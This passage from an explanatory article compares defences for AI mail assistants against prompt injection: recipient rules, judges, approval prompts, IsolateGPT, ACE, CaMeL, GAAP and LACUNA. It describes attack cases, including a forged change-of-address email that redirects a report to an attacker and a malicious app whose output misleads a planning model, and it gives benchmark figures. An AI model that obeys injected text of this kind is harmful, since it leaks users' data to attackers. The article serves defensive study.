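| Content filter | The text of the email | Passes, because a change of address is normal business mail |
| Rule on recipients | The address in the call | Holds the call if the address is new; passes it if the attacker has taken over a contact's account |
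| Judge of the user's task | The request and the call | Passes, because the user asked for the report to go to Anna |
| ToolFence | The source of the address | Blocks the call if only the contacts list may supply the address; passes it if a mail search may |
| SARA | Whether the email urges an action | Passes if the email only states an address; reviews the call if the email asks for the report |
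| The user | Whatever the approval request displays | Depends on whether the address is visible and the user knows the right one |

SARA's result is by design. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* treats an address as ordinary data if it appears only as contact information, and it excludes attacks that rely purely on false data from SARA's scope. Without these limits, the agent could hardly use anything it looked up.

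If Anna really has changed address and wrote the email herself, the request, the text of the email and the call could be word for word the same as in the attack. A check that examines only those three things must give the same answer in both cases, so it will either block an email the user wanted or let the report go to an attacker. A more intelligent judge would have the same problem, because those three things don't show whether Anna wrote the email.

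Whether the request is wanted depends on who wrote the email, and evidence of that has to come from outside the call. One sign is whether the message came from the address Anna has used for years or from one that nobody in the company has seen before. Another is whether her entry in the company directory has changed. These signs can mislead if an attacker has taken over Anna's old account, in which case the surest check is to phone her.

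### Layers and a few good questions

An attacker has to get past all of these checks, but the checks' errors are not independent. If they were, a filter that missed 30% of attacks, a judge that missed 20% and a rule on recipients that missed 10% would together let through only 0.6%. The email about Anna's address passes both the filter and the judge because it looks like normal work. Nasr and colleagues also found that combining several filters didn't stop their attacks.

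Layered checks still make an attack harder. A filter, a judge and a recipient rule each have a good chance of stopping a crude injection that tells the assistant to forward the whole mailbox. The attacker then needs an injection that fits the user's own request. That means learning that the user works with Anna and expects to send her a report, which is hard to do for thousands of people at once. The attacker also gets less, since the false address receives one report, whereas an assistant with no checks could have sent out every message in the mailbox.

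Approval requests can also be much rarer than in Claude Code's first version. Poehnelt recommends keeping them for high-stakes actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file. A company could narrow this further to emails to new outside recipients, much as Workspace Studio can ask only about sensitive data leaving the company. If a user's assistant sends 50 emails a week and two go to new outside addresses, the user gets two requests instead of 50. The 93% figure comes from developers who faced frequent requests, so it doesn't measure how carefully people would treat two a week.

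The wording of the question matters too. "Send the report to Anna?" repeats what the user just typed, and almost anyone would agree to it. A better question would show the full address, state that the user has never written to it, and identify the email the address came from. A system like ToolFence already tracks where a value came from, so it could supply that last detail. If Anna really had changed her address, the user would get the same question and spend a minute phoning her to check.

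## Can the assistant decide what to do before it reads untrusted text?

The checks in the previous section all examine calls from a model that has already read the attacker's text. Researchers have also tried having the model choose its actions when it has seen only the user's request. This can work for "Read today's mail and put any meetings in my calendar", because the request shows that the assistant must search the mail, read it and create events. Only the details, such as the time of Ariel's budget review, have to come from the emails.

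*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treats this approach and sandboxing as two uses of the idea that separation works better when the system's structure enforces it than when it depends on the model following a prompt. The designs below separate the model's decisions from untrusted text that might corrupt them.

### A separate model for each app

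IsolateGPT, which Wu and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, runs each app in a separate process, called a spoke, with its own model and memory. A central hub receives the user's request, and a planning model in the hub chooses which app should handle it and which others might be needed.

For the mail-and-calendar task, the hub would start a spoke for Gmail. The model in that spoke couldn't call the calendar directly. Ordinary software in the spoke would request a calendar function from the hub, and the hub would return the message format the function accepts. If the user agreed, the hub would pass the completed message to the calendar's spoke. Software at both ends drops any message in the wrong format.

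A format check works well for a date or a number. Free text, such as an event's description, can have the right format and still contain instructions, so Wu and colleagues have the user check it. The hub compares each request with its own plan and warns the user if the plan didn't include that exchange between apps.

The IsolateGPT paper reports a test with 1,598 attacks, made up of the InjecAgent cases and 544 new ones aimed at data stored in the system. Without isolation, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded against an assistant that used GPT-4. With isolation, 7.6% got as far as a permission request, each with a warning. Nobody answered the requests in this test, so it doesn't show how many a tired user would have approved.

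IsolateGPT completed ordinary tasks about as well as the assistant without isolation. It added less than 30% to the running time for about three quarters of the queries, but the slowest tenth took more than twice as long. The average time for requests that needed several apps rose from 30 seconds to 65. In a sample of queries, the models cost 1.85 times as much to run. These times don't include the time a user would spend deciding whether to grant permissions, because the test software granted them all automatically.

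The design limits the spread of attacks between apps. It isn't meant to protect an app from hostile text that the app reads, so an attacker's email could still take over the Gmail spoke, which has access to the rest of the mailbox. The system would ask the user before that spoke sent anything.

### How an app's output could steer the hub

Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025) found in *ACE* that hostile text could also reach the hub. IsolateGPT's planning model writes a detailed plan, but the hub keeps only the plan's list of apps. Another model in the hub, the execution manager, then chooses the steps one at a time. Its input includes the raw output of every app that has run so far, so an app that can't reach the others can still send text to the model that directs them all.

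The researchers showed this with two taxi apps and a user who wanted to compare fares. In one attack, a malicious app returned a false warning about fare apps. The execution manager stopped before calling the honest app, and the user got only a vague error message. In another, the malicious app's output led the manager to report an inflated fare for its competitor. A third attack used the app's description instead of its output, and the planning model left out the competitor.

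The first two attacks worked because the hub kept planning after it received results. A mail app that passed on the text of a hostile email could disrupt the hub in the same way, even if the app's developer was honest.

### ACE: plan, match, run

ACE, the design that Li and colleagues propose, stands for Abstract-Concrete-Execute, after its three phases.

In the abstract phase, a model is given only the user's request, not the list of apps the user has installed. It makes up the apps it would need, such as one that loads a document and one that summarises text, and writes a short program that uses them. The program is written in a restricted form of Python and can contain conditions and loops.

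In the concrete phase, ACE matches each made-up app with an installed one. Software first discards apps whose descriptions are too different, and a model then judges the remaining candidates. The model judges each pairing separately, so one app's description can't cause it to reject another app. If several combinations of apps would work, ACE prefers one whose privileges are a strict subset of another's.

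In ACE's execution phase, each app runs in its own container, and a coordinating program passes values between the apps. The planning models never receive an app's output. If the plan specifies a number, the output can only be a number, and if it specifies text, ACE handles the text as data.

Before the program runs, ACE also checks where private data would go. This is information-flow control, which computer scientists developed in the 1970s. Each piece of data has a label, which can be a set of categories such as {financial} or {personal}, and each app has a clearance of the same kind. A call to an app *f* with inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ passes only if

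label(*x*₁) ∪ … ∪ label(*x*ₙ) ⊆ clearance(*f*).

Suppose a plan loads the user's bank details, labelled {financial}, and gives them to a mail app with clearance {personal}. The set {financial} isn't contained in {personal}, so ACE rejects the plan before any app runs.

Analyzing a loop only once can miss a leak. Li and colleagues describe a loop that sends a variable's contents over the network and then loads bank details into that variable. The first pass sends empty text and looks harmless, but the second sends the bank details. ACE therefore repeats its analysis of the loop until the labels stop changing.

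No attack in InjecAgent's 1,054 cases got an attacker's app to run, whichever models the researchers used, because the design only lets planned apps run. The test didn't count other harms, such as a false value that passes through a planned app.

With the best pair of models, ACE completed 75.2% of the user's tasks, meaning that it chose the right apps and they ran without errors. Most failures came from the matching phase, because the planner can't see the installed apps and sometimes makes up one that isn't like any of them. When a single model did both kinds of planning, the completion rate was between 47% and 68%.

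### CaMeL: two models and an interpreter

A mail assistant also needs to find the meeting in an email. CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, uses a second model for this, building on a two-model pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. In that pattern, a privileged model plans tool calls without ever reading untrusted text, which is handled by a quarantined model that can't call any tools.

In CaMeL, the privileged model writes the whole plan as a program in a modified version of Python. A special interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and checks a policy before each tool call. For the mail-and-calendar request, a simplified program might look like this:

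```
threads = search_threads("newer_than:1d")
for t in threads:
    mail = get_thread(t.id)
    m = quarantined_model("Find a proposed meeting", mail,
                          returns = title, start, end, or nothing)
    if m is not nothing:
        create_event(m.title, m.start, m.end)
```

The privileged model writes all of this before anyone has opened an email. When the interpreter reaches Ariel's message, the values have these labels:

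| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `"newer_than:1d"` | The program, based on the user's request | Anyone |
| `mail` | Ariel's email | The user and Ariel |
| `m.title`, `m.start`, `m.end` | Ariel's email, through the quarantined model | The user and Ariel |

An event without guests in a private calendar goes only to the user, so the policy allows the call. If the user had also asked for invitations, the program would need a list of guests. A sensible policy would then let an invitation go out only if every guest may already read everything in it:

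guests ⊆ readers(title) ∩ readers(start) ∩ readers(end)

Ariel passes this test. If the title contained text from someone else's email, Ariel would fail it, and the interpreter would stop the call.

Suppose the next email contains instructions to copy the user's other appointments somewhere the attacker can see them. The quarantined model may well follow them, but it can return only a title and two times. The program has no line that reads the calendar, and nothing in the email can add one. The attack on Gemini that Miggo demonstrated would fail for a similar reason. The target had only asked about the day's meetings, so the program would not have included a function call to create an event.

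The attacker can still get a false appointment into the calendar. The appointment's title is free text, so it could contain instructions for an assistant that reads the calendar later. CaMeL tracks labels only within a single program, so protection in that later session would depend on a policy that treats calendar entries as untrusted.

Labels also have to cover the program's conditions. In the example above, the `if` line creates an event only when an email proposes a meeting, so anyone who can see the calendar learns something about the email. Li and colleagues give a clearer case, in which a program checks the first character of a secret and writes a 0 or a 1 into another variable depending on the result. That variable now reveals part of the secret, but an interpreter that tracked only copying would miss the leak because the program never copies the secret.

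### Fewer completed tasks and more tokens

CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks. In the ToolFence comparison from the previous section, it stopped all of them, but the assistant completed about a third fewer tasks when there was no attack.

Stanley and colleagues measured what it costs to run the AgentDojo tasks with no defence, with CaMeL and with GAAP, their own system.

| Agent | Model | Input tokens | Output tokens | Price |
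|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.09 million | 0.04 million | $6.68 |
| CaMeL | GPT-5 | 1.78 million | 1.01 million | $12.38 |
| GAAP | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.22 million | 0.53 million | $21.96 |

CaMeL appears cheaper than GAAP only because GPT-5 costs less per token. At GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, CaMeL's tokens would cost about $39, nearly six times as much as an unprotected agent's. This comparison is rough because the two models write programs of different lengths. In both designs, most of the extra cost comes from output tokens. An ordinary agent writes one short tool call at a time, while a planner also has to write instructions for situations that may never arise.

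Stanley and colleagues used the older model for CaMeL because the system completed far fewer tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol. A generally better model may therefore be worse at writing the programs CaMeL needs.

### The right action with the wrong value

A fixed plan prevents untrusted text from changing which actions the assistant takes, but the text can still supply false values for those actions. For "Send the report to Anna", the privileged model would write a program that searches the mail, has the quarantined model extract Anna's address and sends the report there. If the search finds the attacker's email about a new address, the program runs as planned and sends the report to the attacker, unless the policy stops it.

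The labels do help here because the interpreter records that the address came from an email, so a policy can require recipient addresses to come from the user's request or contacts. Like ToolFence, such a policy would also hold the report if Anna really had changed her address.

False values can also change which part of a plan runs. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark, AgentPI, to test this. In some tasks, the user gives a condition, such as doing one thing if a report says it will rain and another if it doesn't. In others, the assistant has to find the highest or lowest of several numbers before it acts. The attacker supplies a false fact or interferes with the comparison, and the assistant then takes an action the user allowed for, but in the wrong circumstances.

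In tests of eight defences with GPT-4o-mini, some stopped nearly all attempts to switch to a forbidden tool, but none reliably protected against false values and corrupted reasoning. The tests didn't include CaMeL, ACE or IsolateGPT. A program in CaMeL could compare the numbers itself, so an attacker couldn't confuse a model about which is larger, but it would still use any false numbers the attacker had supplied.

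### "Do what this mail asks"

Suppose Ariel emails a list of jobs, and the user tells the assistant to do them. The privileged model has to write the program without seeing the list, so it can't work out which calls to include, such as moving a file or booking a room. It could write a branch for every foreseeable job, but then the email's contents would determine which branches run, which is the influence the design is supposed to prevent.

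Wang and colleagues call such tasks context-dependent. By their count, 34 of 41 published defences, including CaMeL and ACE, can't handle these tasks on their own. IsolateGPT can handle the tasks with help from the user, who can approve each new exchange between apps.

Many everyday requests fall between the two extremes. The mail-and-calendar task has a loop and a condition, but the user can foresee both. "Sort out my trip" is harder to plan, because a cancelled flight might require a refund, a new booking or a call to a hotel. A planner can write a longer program that covers the likely cases, but the program will have no instructions for a case the planner didn't foresee.

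Someone has to authorise the unforeseen step. The assistant could show Ariel's list to the user, who could then type the jobs as a new request for the privileged model to turn into a program. This keeps the guarantee, but the user has to do part of the work they wanted to delegate. If the planning model reads the list instead, the assistant can continue without the user, but text from an email influences its choice of actions. Two designs from 2026 allow that influence but limit what it can do.

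### GAAP: new plans with old labels

GAAP (April 2026) stores the user's private data under names such as "date of birth", and the model writes plans using these names, without seeing the values. An interpreter runs each plan, labels the data and checks whether the user has allowed each disclosure.

The plan can end by passing selected results back to the model, which then writes a new plan. GAAP treats this as a disclosure to the model's provider, which requires the user's permission. GAAP also attaches the labels of those results to every call in the new plan. If the results came from a private file, the interpreter treats everything in the new plan as if it might contain part of that file.

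Stanley and colleagues illustrate this with a request to email a file to Alice and, if the email goes out, to complete the task described in the file. CaMeL couldn't plan the second part in advance. GAAP can plan it after the model has read the file, but it doesn't check whether the user wants the actions described there.

GAAP also keeps its labels from one task to the next by logging past disclosures. For example, the assistant might give an airline the user's passport number at check-in. If the user later asks it to email the airline's confirmation to a friend, GAAP marks the confirmation as possibly containing the passport number and prompts the user about it. An interpreter that discarded its labels after each task would treat the confirmation as a new document.

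GAAP requires less trust than CaMeL. CaMeL relies on the user's request being genuine, so if a user pasted in an attacker's prompt, the privileged model would write a program to carry it out. GAAP doesn't assume that the request or even the model can be trusted. However, it works with connectors that have clearly defined functions, not with programming tools like Claude Code that run shell commands, so it couldn't simply have replaced the network restrictions in Anthropic's phishing test.

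GAAP blocked every data theft in tests of seven types of attack on 20 tasks. Five types succeeded in at least some tasks against a model acting as judge. Five also succeeded against Conseca, the design by Bagdasarian and Tsai behind Google Cloud's policy engine.

GAAP lost 10% of completed tasks on AgentDyn, but on AgentDojo it completed about as many as an unprotected agent. AgentDyn's developers report that CaMeL completed none of the benchmark's tasks.

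Some of GAAP's failures show how a plan can make a model less careful. In one task, the plan had the quarantined model look for the latest email about resetting a password. The model picked one from a suspicious sender, and the plan used the result without further checks. In another, the plan allowed only one purchase attempt, to prevent double payment. The shop then asked for a one-time code and another attempt, and the assistant gave up.

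GAAP took 188 seconds per task on average, compared with 28 for the unprotected agent. Over a series of 100 tasks, it asked the user 1.5 questions per task, and would have asked 3.8 without its memory of earlier answers. One task led to 57 questions near the start of the series, but only 7 once GAAP could reuse the answers.

### LACUNA: limits on every new piece of code

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, May 2026) also lets the model plan again after it has read something. A developer writes a program in Scala and leaves gaps for the model to fill. Each gap has a description of the task and the type of result it must produce, such as a list of numbers. When the program reaches a gap, the model writes code for it, and Scala's compiler checks the code before any of it runs. That code can contain further gaps, which the model fills once it has more information.

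The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. If the first line of the model's code changed a bank balance and the second line had an error, the balance would stay the same. The compiler's error message goes back to the model, which can try again.

Capabilities control access, much as Hardy proposed for the confused deputy. Code in a gap can read a file or use the network only if the developer has made the matching capability available there. If an attacker's email led the model to write code that sends mail, the compiler would reject that code in a gap without a capability for sending mail. An optional feature of Scala also prevents code from keeping a capability for later use.

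LACUNA can also hide private text from the planning model. The developer wraps the text so that only code without outside effects can process it, and the result stays wrapped. For example, a trusted model on the user's computer can read a wrapped confidential contract without the contract reaching the online planning model.

Zhao and colleagues compared LACUNA with CaMeL's published results and with TACIT, an earlier design of their own that also tracks capabilities in Scala. The table shows the percentage of AgentDojo tasks completed. These figures appear to come from runs with attacks, because each one matches a whole number of attack trials.

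| Model | Design | Banking | Workspace | Slack | Travel | Successful attacks out of 949 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT | 56.9% | 50.5% | 40.0% | 64.3% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LACUNA | 63.2% | 56.3% | 42.9% | 63.6% | 7 |
| o4-mini | CaMeL | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% | 1 |
| o4-mini | TACIT | 59.0% | 52.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% | 1 |
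| o4-mini | LACUNA | 66.0% | 55.5% | 49.5% | 71.4% | 1 |

Switching the model to o4-mini raised CaMeL's result on the travel tasks from almost nothing to the best in the table. CaMeL with o4-mini was also well ahead on the Workspace tasks, which involve mail, calendars and files. A fixed plan therefore needn't make a mail assistant less useful if the model writes good programs.

Seven attacks got through LACUNA with Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is consistent with LACUNA's guarantee, which limits what code can reach but doesn't stop an attacker from misusing a capability that the task needs. AgentDojo's attacks are also fixed texts that don't adapt to the defense. An adaptive attacker couldn't add a line to CaMeL's program, but could look for more effective false values to put into it.

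In a separate test with 392 customer-service tasks, LACUNA solved 76.0% with DeepSeek's V4 Flash model, while an agent with ordinary tool calls solved 90.0%. With a weaker Gemini model, LACUNA solved 29.1% and the ordinary agent solved 33.2%. On the harder telecom tasks, the compiler rejected 89% of the code this model wrote, and the rejected code neither caused harm nor advanced the task.

### Who writes the labels and policies?

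All of these guarantees depend on someone correctly describing what is private and who may have it. In ACE, the user has to label every source of information, including each request. If the user forgets to mark the bank details as financial, the analysis won't flag emailing them. CaMeL needs its policies in advance, so a developer has to decide whether an address from an email may ever receive a document. With LACUNA, the developer has to give each gap only the capabilities it needs.

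GAAP spreads this work over time by asking the user about each new disclosure as it comes up. It still needs a description of each connector, which would state, for instance, that an email goes to its recipient as well as to the mail provider. Stanley and colleagues found that a description took minutes to write, and they expect volunteers to maintain a public collection. A wrong description could hide a leak, so someone would have to check the collection.

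Without a description, GAAP assumes the broadest possible data sharing. If the assistant tried to email some review scores from a file, the user would be asked whether to share everything in the file system with everyone reachable through the mail service. A description narrows the question to one file and one address.

Labels tend to accumulate as data moves through a program. Suppose the assistant summarises 30 emails, each of which only the user and its sender may read. The people who may read the summary are those who may read all 30 emails:

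{user, sender 1} ∩ {user, sender 2} ∩ … ∩ {user, sender 30} = {user}

If the user then asks the assistant to send the summary to Ariel, the policy blocks the request, even if the summary contains nothing that Ariel shouldn't see. The interpreter can't detect this because it records which emails went into the quarantined model but not which ones affected a given sentence.

ACE's rule for apps is stricter still. It labels the output of each call with the app's full clearance. If a mail app with clearance {personal, financial} returns only a meeting time, ACE labels the time {personal, financial}, so a calendar app cleared only for {personal} can't receive it. The rule is safe, since ACE can't monitor what the app did with its access, but in this case it blocks a harmless step.

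Developers can reduce the problem by splitting tasks into smaller pieces. In the mail-and-calendar program, the quarantined model reads one thread at a time, so Ariel's meeting carries only the labels from Ariel's thread. If the program gave it the whole day's mail at once, every event would carry the labels of every sender. GAAP had no failures from excessive labels in its own 20 tasks, but those tasks were much simpler than years of mixed correspondence.

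A policy can also grant exceptions, such as letting a time and date go to anyone. Each exception means that the system stops tracking some information. A date reveals little in most emails, but it reveals a good deal in an email from a hospital. If the interpreter asks the user instead, it brings back the approval fatigue that Anthropic found with Claude Code.

### Putting fixed plans into products

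Wu and colleagues released the code for IsolateGPT and worked with LlamaIndex, a popular kit for building agents, to offer it there. The code for GAAP is also public. A company would still have to rebuild much of its assistant to use such a design. Of the 41 defences that Wang and colleagues examined, seven need large changes to an agent's architecture, such as a second model, while about half can be added to an existing agent.

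Existing products contain some parts of this design. In Google's Workspace Studio, a person chooses the steps of a flow before it reads any mail, so the plan is fixed without a privileged model. Its protection is weaker than CaMeL's if a step lets Gemini choose actions, or if no rule tracks where a recipient's address came from. Cloudflare's Code Mode has a model write programs that call several services, but an ordinary JavaScript engine doesn't track labels. Stanley and colleagues considered standard Python for GAAP but found the existing tools for tracking data in it incomplete, so they wrote a smaller language.

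A company could use different designs for different requests. Adding meetings to the calendar each morning is a routine job, so the company could have a model write the program once, then test it and reuse it instead of generating a new plan every day. For "do what this mail asks", the assistant could start a separate session that can read Ariel's email and save drafts, but can't open the rest of the mailbox or send anything.
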